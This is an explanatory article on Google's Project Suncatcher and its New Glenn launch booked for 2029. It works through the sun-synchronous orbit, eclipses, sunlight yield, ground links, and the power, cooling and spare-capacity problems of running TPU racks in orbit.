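# Google's 2029 New Glenn launch for Project Suncatcher, its plan for AI computing in orbit

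## What has Google booked, and what is Project Suncatcher?

On 19 November 2026, Google and Blue Origin, the rocket company Jeff Bezos founded, announced that Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket will carry several Google satellites into orbit. They aim to launch in the first quarter of 2029. The satellites are part of Project Suncatcher, Google's research project on running AI in space. Each will run on solar power and carry tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips Google designs for training and running AI models. A satellite or group of satellites used mainly for computing is called an orbital data center.

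Both companies published statements that day. In "Google Selects Blue Origin's New Glenn for Project Suncatcher", Blue Origin described the deal as a launch services agreement, the standard contract for a ride to orbit. According to EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026), the company also said that the satellites will go to a sun-synchronous orbit and that each could provide about as much computing capacity as one data-center rack. Google's statement was a short blog post by Travis Beals, the senior director of Project Suncatcher, titled *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch* (2026). Beals described the flight as the project's first on a heavy-lift rocket and the project as a "long-term moonshot".

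Reuters' *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (2026) gives the fullest account, adding that this will be the first heavy-lift flight dedicated to the project and that the orbit offers near-continuous sunlight. Europa Press' *Google confía en Blue Origin para poner en órbita los primeros satélites* (2026) attributes the choice of rocket and the 2029 date to both companies. Slashdot's *Google Signs Deal With Blue Origin to Send Satellite Data Centers* (2026), which reproduces a report by the technology site Engadget, wrongly says that the rocket will carry "several" TPUs and that the 2029 launch will be the first. The rocket will carry several satellites, and a test satellite with four TPUs has been in orbit since October 2026.

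### How big the booking is

A rack is the standard cabinet that holds servers in a data center. Racks of different generations differ severalfold in how many chips they hold and how much power they draw, so "about one rack" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Even so, the 2029 flight is small compared with a large AI data center, which has thousands of racks, since several satellites with one rack each would equal a single short row.

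The current version of New Glenn can carry 45 metric tons to low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground, according to the Luxembourg Space Agency's company profile *Blue Origin*. That is near the top of the range for heavy-lift rockets, which is roughly 20 to 50 metric tons. New Glenn's fairing, the shell that protects satellites during launch, is seven meters wide and has twice the volume of any commercial five-meter-class fairing, according to SatNews (2022).

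The companies have not disclosed how much the satellites weigh, but these figures allow a rough upper limit. A sun-synchronous orbit is a near-polar orbit whose plane turns once a year, so it keeps the same angle to the Sun. A rocket can lift less to such an orbit than to an easterly one because it gets no boost from the Earth's rotation. Together, the satellites should therefore weigh less than 45 tons if they launch on the current version of the rocket. If "several" means five, that is under nine tons each. They may well be much lighter, since folded solar panels and radiators can fill the rocket's fairing long before they reach its weight limit.

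"Dedicated" means that one customer buys the whole launch. On a rideshare, satellites from many customers share a rocket, and all the customers accept the orbit and date on offer. Google's test satellite went up on SpaceX's Transporter-18 rideshare (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). A rideshare suits one small satellite, but a customer with several large ones that must all reach one particular orbit has more reason to pay for its own rocket.

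Blue Origin disclosed neither the value of the deal nor the number of satellites, EconoTimes noted. Press reports on the day of the announcement also gave no mass, altitude or chip generation, and did not mention customers or the work the satellites will do. Google's earlier research offers hints, though nothing ties the 2029 satellites to them. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper that set out the project, works through an example at an altitude of 650 km. It also reports radiation tests on Trillium, a TPU generation that will be more than three years old by early 2029, so the satellites may well carry a newer chip.

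The most important missing detail is probably what workloads the satellites will run. The same hardware could serve paying customers or run test programs, and only a satellite serving customers would be a data center in the commercial sense. Reuters described the purpose as examining whether solar energy can support intensive computing in space, which sounds much more like a test.

### What the agreement commits each side to

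The contract is private, but launch services agreements usually follow a common pattern. The launch company agrees to put a payload of a set mass into a set orbit within a set period, and to do the engineering needed to fit the satellites to the rocket. The customer agrees to deliver satellites on time that meet the rocket's limits on size, weight and vibration, and to pay in installments, some due long before liftoff. US law also requires the two sides of a commercial launch to waive claims against each other for damage. A customer whose satellites are destroyed with the rocket normally turns to an insurer or to the contract's terms for a second flight.

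Google's agreement specifies a payload, a rocket and a target quarter, which makes it firmer than some announcements that look similar. When NASA added New Glenn to its launch services catalog, for example, Blue Origin gained only the right to compete for missions.

Google's booking is also much smaller than the contracts customers sign to launch a whole satellite network. Amazon booked 12 launches with Blue Origin over five years, with options for up to 15 more, for the internet constellation then called Project Kuiper. The reports of the Google agreement mention one flight and no options. If Google had already decided to build orbital data centers in quantity, it would probably have signed a deal closer to Amazon's.

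The launch date is the least firm part of the booking. Launch contracts usually set a window of several months, which the parties narrow as the flight approaches. They also usually let either side postpone, often for a fee after a grace period. The rocket can cause a delay if a failure grounds it or earlier customers' flights run late, and the satellites can cause one just as easily. A rideshare flight leaves without a satellite that isn't ready, but a dedicated flight has nothing else to carry, so a delay to either the rocket or the satellites delays the mission.

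"Targeted for the first quarter of 2029" is best read as the date both companies are planning around, and New Glenn's history is a reason for caution about it. Amazon booked New Glenn in April 2022, according to SatNews, and the rocket first flew nearly three years later. Blue Origin must also recover from an explosion on its launch pad in May 2026.

### Where Project Suncatcher came from

Google introduced the project on 4 November 2025. The announcement, *Meet Project Suncatcher, a research moonshot to scale machine learning compute* (2025), groups it with the company's work on self-driving cars and quantum computers. "Moonshot" is Google's word for research with a distant goal and a real chance of failure. Here the goal is a network of solar-powered satellites that carry TPUs and pass data among themselves. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues work backward from a future in which most AI computation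 happens in space to a nearer milestone, a system in orbit that performs about as well as a data center on the ground.

Google's researchers begin their case for Project Suncatcher with data centers' growing demand for energy. They report that Google cut the energy each Gemini query uses by a factor of 33 in one year, but demand still rose quickly because the use of AI products grew faster than their efficiency. New data centers also need grid connections and land, and many need water for cooling. The researchers expect AI to be a general-purpose technology like electricity or the steam engine, in which case these demands will keep growing.

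They would use sunlight instead. In certain orbits a solar panel is in sunshine almost all the time, and over a year it receives up to eight times as much solar energy as a panel at middle latitudes on Earth. The Sun's total output of 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts is more than 100 trillion times humanity's electricity production, but this adds little to the argument for computing in orbit, since the sunlight that reaches the ground is also vastly more than people use.

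The paper traces the idea of solar power from space to "Reason", a short story that Isaac Asimov published in 1941. The obstacle has been getting the power to Earth. A satellite has to convert its electricity into microwaves or laser light and beam it to a large receiver on the ground, which converts it back into electricity, and each conversion loses some of the energy.

Suncatcher needs no power beam because its chips ride on the same satellite as the solar panels and use the electricity there. Only requests and answers have to travel between orbit and the ground, and data is far easier to send than power on the scale of a power station. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect ordinary radio to be enough for a pilot project, but they think a full system would eventually need laser links to the ground.

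The strength of this case depends on cost, which the eightfold figure leaves out. A company that wants more solar power on the ground can build more panels, plus batteries for the night. Putting one panel in orbit is worthwhile if building it for space and launching it adds less cost than seven more panels on the ground, with their land and storage. The savings must also cover everything else launched with the panel, including chips that can survive radiation and a cooling system that works without air. Unnamed experts cited by Reuters think launch costs, engineering problems and limited satellite production could keep orbital data centers years away from commercial use. Computing in orbit could in principle save land and water, but a few racks in 2029 will not relieve any power grid.

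The Google team prefers many smaller satellites that fly close together, which would let Google add capacity in steps. Others have proposed single giant structures, far larger than any rocket could carry in one piece. The team argues that people or robots would have to assemble these in space, that they would have more trouble dodging debris, and that the structure itself would add mass. The 2025 paper left open how many TPUs each satellite should carry, since that depends on economics and engineering. For the 2029 flight, each satellite will carry "about a rack", and the satellites have to fit inside an existing rocket.

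The public steps so far, with those still to come, are these:

- November 2025: Google announces the project and plans two prototype satellites with Planet Labs, a satellite company, by early 2027.
- October 2026: a prototype with four TPUs reaches orbit on a SpaceX rideshare.
- November 2026: Google and Blue Origin announce the New Glenn booking.
- 2027: the pair of prototypes from the 2025 plan is due, with early in the year as the original target.
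- First quarter of 2029: New Glenn is due to launch several satellites of about one rack each.

Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026) describes the October flight as the first step of a long-term research project, whose data Google will use to refine later designs. EconoTimes pointed out that Blue Origin did not explain how the planned pair of satellites relates to the 2029 flight. Google seems to intend to learn from the small satellites before it finishes the large ones. If both launches keep to schedule, it will have about two years between the pair and the New Glenn launch, which isn't long to go from a handful of chips to a rack.

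Agüera y Arcas and colleagues project that launch prices may fall to $200 per kilogram or less by the mid-2030s, a level they think would no longer be prohibitive. They argue for starting on the early milestones before then because a project like this takes so long to reach scale. A flight in early 2029 would come roughly five years before the projected price drop, so Google can treat the cost of this launch as research spending.

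## Which orbit will the satellites use, and how much sunlight does it give?

The 2029 satellites will go to a sun-synchronous orbit, almost certainly the dawn-dusk version, which follows the line between day and night. At 650 km, the altitude in Google's 2025 paper, a satellite there is in sunlight about 96% of the year. The main drawback is that communication is harder, because the satellites pass any given ground station only briefly.

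### How the orbit keeps pace with the Sun

If the Earth were perfectly round, an orbit would keep its orientation relative to the stars, so sunlight would strike it from a different direction each month as the Earth moved around the Sun. Within three months, a satellite that started above the day-night line would be passing through the Earth's shadow on every orbit.

The Earth's spin makes the equator bulge, so the radius there is about 21 km larger than at the poles. The extra mass pulls a little harder on a satellite near the equator. Over many orbits this leaves the tilt of the orbit alone but slowly swings the whole plane around the Earth's axis, much as a leaning top swings around the vertical. This motion is precession, and Cooper and Nikas (2026), in *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame*, give its rate for a circular orbit:

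dΩ/dt = −(3/2) × n × J₂ × (R/a)² × cos i

- dΩ/dt is the rate at which the plane turns, with eastward counted as positive.
- n is the satellite's angular speed, √(μ/a³), where μ is the Earth's gravitational constant, 398,600 km³/s².
- J₂ is the size of the bulge's effect on gravity, 0.0010826.
- R is the Earth's equatorial radius, 6,378 km.
- a is the radius of the orbit, which is R plus the altitude.
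- i is the inclination, the angle between the orbit and the equator.

Seen from the Earth, the Sun drifts eastward against the stars by 360° in 365.24 days, or 0.9856° a day. An orbit is sun-synchronous if its plane turns eastward at the same rate. The formula for the plane's rotation has a minus sign, so cos i must be negative, which means the inclination i must be more than 90°. The satellite passes near both poles and travels slightly against the Earth's rotation.

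At 650 km, a is 7,028 km and (R/a)² is 0.824. The satellite completes an orbit in 97.7 minutes, so n is about 5,305° a day. With these values, the plane turns by −7.09° × cos i each day. For that to equal 0.9856°, cos i must be −0.139, which gives an inclination of 98.0°. The required inclination increases with altitude. Cooper and Nikas list 97.4° at 500 km and 99.5° at 1,000 km.

### Dawn-dusk orbits and their eclipses

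The altitude fixes the inclination, but the designer can still choose which way the orbital plane faces. If the satellite crosses the equator at local noon and midnight, the Sun lies roughly in the plane of the orbit, and at 650 km the satellite spends about 35 minutes of each orbit in shadow. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the satellite crosses the equator at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. instead, so the plane faces the Sun almost directly and the satellite circles above the boundary between day and night.

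The satellites' orbit still has eclipses, because its plane follows only the Sun's average motion. Over the year, the Sun moves between 23.4° north and 23.4° south of the equator, and the orbit is tilted 8° from the poles. Near one of the solstices these two angles add up, so the Sun is about 58.6° above the orbital plane instead of the ideal 90°. A satellite at 650 km avoids the Earth's shadow only if that angle is at least 65.2°, so every orbit passes through the shadow for about six weeks on either side of that solstice.

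Cooper and Nikas modeled Google's 650 km example and found eclipses on 87 days a year, lasting up to 19.7 minutes each and totaling 338 hours. There is good reason to trust these numbers because the same model reproduces the eclipse seasons of satellites already in orbit. Hinode, a solar observatory in a dawn-dusk orbit at 680 km, has eclipses of up to 20 minutes from early May to early August. The model gives 8 May to 4 August and a maximum of 19.2 minutes.

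Battery size depends more on the longest eclipse than on total sunlight over the year. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) calculates battery mass by dividing the energy a satellite uses during an eclipse by the energy each kilogram of battery can deliver, after allowing for aging and the charge that must stay in it. With values from the middle of Turyshev's ranges (200 watt-hours per kilogram, half the charge usable, 80% of capacity left at the end of life), an orbit with 96% sunlight and a 19.7-minute longest eclipse needs about 4 kg of battery per kilowatt. A noon-midnight orbit, with 64% sunlight, would need about 7 kg.

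The larger gain is less battery wear. A dawn-dusk satellite at this altitude goes through roughly 1,300 eclipses a year, against 5,400 on a noon-midnight orbit, so the operator can drain the batteries more deeply each time. The panels also have to recharge the batteries between eclipses, and on the worst days, by Turyshev's formula, they must produce nearly 30% more power than the satellite itself uses. Google could avoid much of this by idling the chips in shadow, which would lose less than 4% of the year's computing. That might be a good trade for a research flight.

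A higher orbit would eliminate eclipses. Cooper and Nikas find that this becomes possible at about 1,400 km, though at that altitude the orbital plane has to be placed very precisely. A rival design, described in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025), uses an orbit at about 1,600 km. Radiation, communication delay and launch cost all increase with altitude, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues preferred a low orbit for its shorter delays and cheaper launches.

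Google does not appear to have publicly confirmed that the 2029 flight will use a dawn-dusk orbit. Its 2025 paper envisions one for the eventual system, and Beals (2025), in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, called it likely. Reuters also reports "near-continuous sunlight", which strongly suggests a dawn-dusk orbit. The term "sun-synchronous" alone would not, since many imaging satellites fly sun-synchronous orbits that cross the equator in mid-morning and pass through shadow on every lap. According to Cooper and Nikas, an orbital plane at 600 km can be only about half an hour of local time away from the ideal before the satellite spends more than 5% of the year in shadow.

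### Does a panel in orbit get eight times as much sunlight?

Above the atmosphere, a panel facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts per square meter. Over a year, that comes to about 11,900 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per square meter, or roughly 11,500 after subtracting the eclipses at 650 km. Google's ratio of eight holds only if a panel on the ground receives about 1,430 kWh per square meter a year.

That is close to what a flat panel gets in Boston, at 42° north. The ground figures below are rounded long-run averages for Boston and for Phoenix, in the Arizona desert.

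| Panel on the ground | Sunlight per year (kWh per square meter) | Advantage of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, lying flat | 1,400 | 8 times |
| Boston, tilted toward the south | 1,700 | 7 times |
| Phoenix, lying flat | 2,100 | 5.5 times |
| Phoenix, tilted toward the south | 2,400 | 5 times |
| Phoenix, turning to follow the Sun | 3,200 | 3.6 times |

So the claim is fair for a flat panel at a mid-latitude site, but it overstates the advantage as a general rule. A company choosing between orbit and the ground probably wouldn't build its solar farm in Boston. Large desert farms already turn their panels to follow the Sun, usually around one axis, which captures somewhat less sunlight than the last row of the table shows. Orbit's advantage over such a farm is about fourfold.

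Agüera y Arcas and colleagues limited their claim to sunlight received and to mid-latitudes. Beals wrote that a panel can be up to eight times more productive "than on earth", which leaves out the latitude and describes power produced rather than sunlight received. Power produced also depends on losses. In orbit, radiation and temperature swings wear panels out, and Turyshev assumes that they end their lives with 75% to 95% of their original output. Panels on the ground lose power to dust, heat and the conversion to grid power.

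The ratio also doesn't include the energy storage that solar panels on the ground need to supply power at night. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit is in Earth's shadow for less than 20 minutes at a time.

### What the orbit costs

Some of the dawn-dusk orbit's drawbacks come at launch. The rocket gives up the boost from the Earth's rotation, about 400 meters per second in Florida, so it can carry less payload. It must also lift off at a set time of day, when the launch site passes under the chosen orbital plane. The orbit is also popular. Starcloud, a startup that plans orbital data centers, has applied to put up to 88,000 satellites in dawn-dusk orbits between 600 and 850 km.

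Communication is the bigger problem. A satellite at 650 km crosses the sky quickly, so a ground station can use it for at most about nine minutes per pass if the satellite must be at least 10° above the horizon. A station near the equator gets two or three such passes a day, clustered around dawn and dusk, for a total of roughly 20 minutes. The satellites in Google's design fly close together and all pass at once, so adding more does not lengthen the contact. Stations near the poles get much more contact time because the satellites come into range on nearly every orbit. Even so, *Deep Tech to Space* (2026) lists short visibility windows, limited capacity and complicated scheduling among the constraints on ground-station networks.

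The delay depends on where the user is and what time it is there. A signal takes about two milliseconds to reach a satellite directly overhead. But at noon on the equator, every point of a dawn-dusk orbit is about a quarter of the way around the world. Laser relays between satellites could cover that distance in a little under 40 milliseconds each way, and optical fiber on the ground in about 50. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept longer delays to some places in return for more power. Tens of milliseconds would hardly bother someone waiting for a chatbot's answer. These figures assume that a chain of relays or ground stations is always available, however. Without one, a user at noon has to wait until evening for a satellite to pass overhead.

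### Which AI work suits the orbit

Turyshev suggests comparing computing jobs by how much data they move between orbit and ground for each unit of energy the computers use. Jobs that do a lot of computing on little data have the lowest ratios and suit orbit best, especially if nobody needs the result right away. Interactive services and work that depends on large stores of data on Earth are poor fits.

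As a rough example, suppose a satellite draws 100 kilowatts, one of the sizes Turyshev models, and has a one-gigabit-per-second radio link for 20 minutes a day. It can exchange 150 gigabytes a day while using 2,400 kWh, or about 60 megabytes per kWh. A written exchange with a chatbot may involve a few kilobytes and a fraction of a watt-hour, or perhaps 10 to 30 megabytes per kWh. The link could therefore carry the volume of text, but a chatbot that people can reach for only 20 minutes a day is of little use. The satellite could summarize a large batch of documents overnight, but it couldn't search a video archive stored on the ground, because the link couldn't carry that much video.

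The Google team's view that radio is enough for a pilot is therefore quite plausible, as long as the pilot runs batch jobs or tests. Laser links would allow much higher data rates. NASA's TBIRD mission sent data from low orbit to the ground at 200 gigabits per second in 2023, and five minutes at that rate would move 7.5 terabytes. But clouds block lasers and turbulent air disturbs them, so an operator would need ground stations in several places with different weather.

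Data collected in space is an easier case for orbital computing. The European Space Agency's Φsat-1 satellite, for example, used onboard AI to discard cloudy images before sending the rest to Earth. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who cite this example in *AI Infrastructure in Space*, expect satellites in the near term to handle tasks that are urgent or save bandwidth, while training and long-term storage stay on the ground.

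Google also has to send new models up to the satellites. At one gigabit per second and 20 minutes a day, a one-terabyte model would take about a week to upload, and uplinks are often slower than downlinks. Google can load models before launch, but they would soon be out of date at the current pace of AI progress. Sending only the parts that changed helps with ordinary software. Li and colleagues report that a system that does this on the BUPT-2 satellite cut the time needed to transmit application updates by 57% on average. But a newly trained model may share few of its numbers with the old one, so this method may save much less time.

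It is harder to say whether training suits orbit. By Turyshev's measure, a long training run suits orbit well if its data is already on board, because little has to be sent to the ground while it runs. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) concludes that training the largest language models in orbit is unlikely to compete with data centers on Earth, while running finished models there may be feasible. The two results are compatible because van Berkel's analysis depends on the traffic among the computers themselves, which can be enormous in training even when the ground link is almost idle.

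## How can a satellite power and cool a rack of AI chips?

Google and Blue Origin do not appear to have published a detailed design of the 2029 satellites as of early December 2026, and Reuters and other outlets gave no figures for power or panel area. As a rough estimate from basic physics, a satellite that uses 100 kilowatts needs at least 370 square meters of solar panels and about 85 square meters of radiator, a panel that gets rid of heat by emitting infrared light. Satellites already use both solar panels and radiators. The harder problems are carrying the heat from a few dozen small chips to the radiator and keeping the computer useful for years when nobody can repair it.

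### How much power a TPU rack draws

Google's public documents don't seem to state the power of a single rack, but it can be estimated from them. Google's *Ironwood* (2025), which introduced the company's seventh-generation TPU, puts a full "pod" of 9,216 chips at nearly 10 megawatts. Makhija's *TPU Rack Overview* (2025) shows 64 chips per rack and 144 racks per pod. That makes just under 70 kilowatts per rack, or a little over one kilowatt per chip, including each chip's share of the host computers and network. The estimate is rough because Google doesn't specify which equipment the 10 megawatts covers. ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) also treats the 10-megawatt figure as the pod's power consumption.

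A rack in 2029 could draw a quite different amount of power. Google's eighth-generation TPUs do twice as much work per watt as Ironwood, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*. If "about a rack" means the capacity of an Ironwood rack, the newer chips could provide it with about 35 kilowatts. But Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists a coming model that fits twice the silicon into the same rack space, so a full rack of new chips may well need more than 100 kilowatts. The example below uses 100 kilowatts, an illustrative figure that isn't based on Google's design.

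### From sunlight to the chips

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume solar cells that convert 22% of sunlight into electricity and cover 90% of the panel. With 1.361 kilowatts of sunlight per square meter, the sum is:

1.361 × 0.22 × 0.90 = 0.27 kilowatts per square meter

100 ÷ 0.27 = about 370 square meters

That is a little smaller than a basketball court, and it is a minimum because it assumes that the cells are new and face the Sun directly, and that the computer gets all the power. Turyshev allows for aging cells, battery charging and the satellite's other equipment, and calculates 5,640 square meters for one megawatt of computing, which scales down to 564 square meters for 100 kilowatts.

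Existing solar arrays could supply this much power. The newest roll-out arrays on the International Space Station produce 28 kilowatts each, according to *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026). Four of them would supply the example satellite and weigh less than two tons, based on the paper's figure for power per kilogram. Their cells convert about 31% of sunlight into electricity, which makes the arrays compact but expensive. At the paper's estimate of $50 to $100 per watt, 100 kilowatts would cost $5 million to $10 million.

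The satellite has to convert the electricity between the array and the chips. A TPU rack on the ground takes in alternating current at 416 volts and turns it into direct current, as Makhija shows. Solar panels produce direct current, so a satellite can skip that step, but it needs regulators because a panel's voltage changes with its temperature and the load. The chips run at less than one volt, so a one-kilowatt chip draws more than 1,000 amps. Carrying that much current takes thick, heavy cables, so engineers keep the voltage high until the power is close to the chip. Each conversion loses a few percent of the power as heat.

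The load also fluctuates. *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025) reports that large training runs can change a data center's demand by megawatts within seconds or even milliseconds. One rack's swings are much smaller, but a satellite has no grid to absorb them, and a solar array's voltage collapses if the load exceeds the available solar power. Google's racks on the ground have backup batteries and controls that can limit their power within 15 milliseconds. A satellite could use the same methods, and it already needs batteries for eclipses.

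Nearly all of the 100 kilowatts becomes heat, because computing stores no energy and the radio and laser links send only a little away. The cooling system therefore has to remove about as much power as the array supplies, for as long as the chips run.

In Google's 2025 paper, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose cooling the chips with heat pipes and radiators. A heat pipe is a sealed tube containing a little liquid, which boils at the hot end and condenses at the cold end. A wick then draws the liquid back. Heat pipes need no pump, which is why the team prefers such passive methods where they can work. A pumped loop can carry more heat over longer distances. To move 100 kilowatts with water that warms by 10 °C as it passes the chips, a pump has to circulate about 2.4 liters per second.

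### Why it is hard to cool a computer in cold space

Deep space has a temperature of about −270 °C, but it contains almost nothing that could carry heat away. A data center cools its chips by convection. Air or water absorbs heat from a hot surface and moves on, and cooler fluid takes its place. A fan that blows room-temperature air over a surface at 60 °C can remove about two kilowatts per square meter, and flowing water can remove far more. There is no fluid outside a satellite to take the heat, so it can leave only as infrared light.

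The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

- P is the heat emitted, in watts.
- ε is the emissivity, which compares the surface with a perfect emitter and lies between 0 and 1.
- σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.
- A is the emitting area, which includes both faces of a panel if both have a view of space.
- T is the temperature in kelvin, or degrees Celsius plus 273.

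By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a panel at 60 °C (333 kelvin) with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates about 630 watts per square meter from each face, or 1,260 from both. The satellite would need about 80 square meters of panel to shed 100 kilowatts.

The radiator also absorbs heat. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the Sun stays on roughly the same side of the satellite, so the radiator can stay edge-on to it and avoid most direct sunlight. But it still absorbs infrared radiation from the Earth. At 650 km, a panel with its edge toward the ground absorbs roughly 50 watts per square meter on each face, which raises the required area to about 86 square meters. If one face pointed straight at the Sun, the radiator would need more than 110 square meters, even with a fresh white coating that absorbs only 20% of the sunlight.

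Because heat output depends on the fourth power of temperature, the area changes quickly as the panel gets hotter:

| Radiator temperature | Heat emitted by both faces (watts per square meter) | Area for 100 kW (square meters) | Area including the Earth's infrared (square meters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 750 | 133 | 153 |
| 40 °C | 980 | 102 | 113 |
| 60 °C | 1,260 | 80 | 86 |
| 80 °C | 1,590 | 63 | 67 |
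| 100 °C | 1,980 | 51 | 53 |

This favors a hot radiator, but the chips have to be even hotter, because heat flows only from hot to cold and every layer between the chip and the radiator needs a temperature difference. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's Rubin graphics processor (GPU) runs at 85 to 90 °C with coolant at 45 °C. They think the limit for the coolant is about 60 °C, since above that the chip would have to slow down sharply to stay under its maximum of 105 °C.

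Hot chips are also less efficient. In the same model, raising the coolant and radiator from 45 °C to 60 °C increases the energy for each token, or piece of text the AI generates, by 29%, but each square meter of radiator emits only 20% more heat. A satellite with the hotter radiator would therefore need 29% more solar power and slightly more radiator area for the same amount of AI work. The model extrapolates from a single operating point of a GPU, so the best temperature for a TPU may differ. But it suggests that the smallest radiator that can keep the chips working is probably not the best choice.

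Published designs have much larger radiators than the simple calculation gives. Turyshev's design has 2,500 square meters for one megawatt, which would be 250 for the example satellite. A panel that emitted from only one face and ran at 25 °C would need about that much area. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* gives each two-kilowatt computer a radiator of about two by three meters that weighs around 5 kg. Fifty of these would cover 300 square meters and weigh 250 kg, which is under one kilogram per square meter and very light for panels with liquid inside.

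### Is heat an obstacle or just a question of size?

The satellites that have run AI in orbit give skeptics some support. Measurements from China's BUPT-1 satellite show that heat and available energy limit how much of its computer it can use, according to Li and colleagues. In another of their orbital tests, overheating interrupted an AI model, so the software had to be able to save its work and resume later. Heat limits Google's October 2026 prototype to running its four TPUs for 15 minutes at a time, according to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026).

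These satellites are small, though, and have little room for radiators. Their limits show what happens when the radiator is too small for the computer, but not whether a large enough radiator can fly.

Brandon Lucia, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that more computing power means more heat in the confined space inside a satellite, and that researchers have already proven much of the technology. Beals told NPR that the radiators are among the heaviest parts of the prototype and that the Suncatcher team is looking for more efficient ways to cool the chips. Google calls cooling "a crucial research challenge".

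*Space-CIM (2026)* simulates a GPU with separate memory chips and too little radiator capacity, and finds severe hotspots that force the GPU to slow down. It favors chips that compute inside the memory, which spread the heat more evenly. TPUs also have stacks of memory beside the processor, so they could well have the same problem. However, the simulations assume a limited radiator, and engineers can build a larger one.

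Other engineers treat cooling mainly as a matter of area and mass. Turyshev calls it a "radiative-area problem" and sizes the radiator like any other part. Whether the satellite can compete on cost is a separate question. The International Space Station's main external cooling system already pumps ammonia through large fold-out radiators and can shed about 70 kilowatts, the power of one Ironwood rack.

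The solar panels can shed their heat without pipes or pumps because it is already spread over a large surface. Sunlight delivers about 500 kilowatts to the 370 square meters of panels in the example. If the panels absorb 82% of it, as Gaalema and colleagues assume, and turn 100 kilowatts into electricity, they have to shed more than 300 kilowatts of heat. The computer produces only a third as much heat, but that heat is concentrated in 64 packages that each fit in a hand.

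The difficulty, then, is in spreading the heat, and part of that looks manageable. Gaalema and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which vapor chambers, which are flat heat pipes, handled more than 700 watts per square centimeter, while their own design needs about 60. But vapor chambers spread heat over only about a meter, and a separate radiator of 80 square meters extends much farther. Google would need many long heat pipes or a pumped loop, either of which would have to be light enough to launch and reliable enough to run untended for years. That seems achievable at 100 kilowatts, but centralized cooling would be much harder for a satellite with many megawatts.

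### Separate parts or integrated panels

A conventional satellite has a solar array, a body that holds the computer, and a radiator. Each needs its own supporting structure, and cables and coolant lines connect them. Gaalema and colleagues propose combining all three in one thin panel. Solar cells cover the front, a vapor chamber forms the back and radiates the heat, and the computer sits between them. The vapor chamber also supports the solar cells, so they can be very thin.

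Each panel is 1.7 meters on a side and provides one kilowatt for computing. The full satellite has about 16,000 panels in a sheet roughly 20 meters wide and 2,200 meters long. It produces 16 megawatts and weighs about 150 tons. SpaceX's Starship, a much larger rocket than New Glenn, would carry it rolled up around a central cylinder. The panels weigh 3.1 kg per square meter, including 2.4 kg for the radiator. The whole satellite provides about 112 kilowatts per ton.

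The table scales both designs to 100 kilowatts of computing. This flatters the integrated design, because the central body would not shrink in proportion.

| | Separate parts (Turyshev) | Integrated panels (Gaalema and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Solar area | 564 square meters | 290 square meters |
| Radiator area | 250 square meters | 290 square meters, on the back of the same panels |
| Total mass | 3.4 to 5.9 tons | 0.9 tons |

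Much of the difference comes from the integrated design's assumptions. Nearly every component is custom-made. The solar cells combine silicon with perovskite, a newer material, and still have to pass radiation tests for a five-year mission. The chips, with their circuit boards, shielding and wiring, weigh about 0.7 kg per kilowatt. A computer built from Google's current trays, with their cold plates and connectors, would probably weigh many times more.

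The design also assumes continuous sunlight at 1,000 km altitude, and its mass budget includes no batteries. According to Cooper and Nikas's eclipse model, a satellite at that height would still pass through shadow during part of the year. Its computers would stop there, and the water in its thin panels could start to freeze within about ten minutes.

Gaalema and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet worked out how a flexible sheet that extends 1,100 meters on each side would twist and bend, and they rank this as the most serious structural risk. They also designed the satellite only for running finished AI models, because training needs faster connections than the panels would have.

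Still, the basic idea simplifies cooling. Each kilowatt of heat has to travel only about a meter, there is no pump to fail, and the chips run at about 40 °C, which makes them more efficient. The drawback is that the radiator is cooler, emits from only one side, and has to be as large as the solar array. The same team's design with separate parts and a 60 °C radiator needs a radiator only about a third the area of the array.

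Google's researchers expect to move in this direction eventually. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues have assumed a conventional layout so far, but they compare the long-term path to that of smartphones, whose makers combined many separate components on one chip. The launch is a little over two years away, so the 2029 satellites will probably use separate parts.

### Spares instead of repairs

A technician can replace a failed TPU on the ground, but nobody can do that in orbit at a reasonable price. Lucia told NPR that the cost and complexity of upkeep might be 10 or even 100 times higher there. Astronauts have replaced failed cooling pumps on the International Space Station, but the Suncatcher satellites will have no crew. The simplest solution, according to Google's 2025 paper, is to launch more chips than the satellite needs.

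Google's data centers already keep spares, but they share them among many racks. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a pod of 144 racks that can run four large jobs on 128 racks and keep 16 in reserve. Optical switches disconnect a faulty rack and connect a spare, and staff repair the faulty equipment later. Without these switches, each rack would probably need its own spare chips and extra switching equipment, which the paper suggests could take up nearly half the rack.

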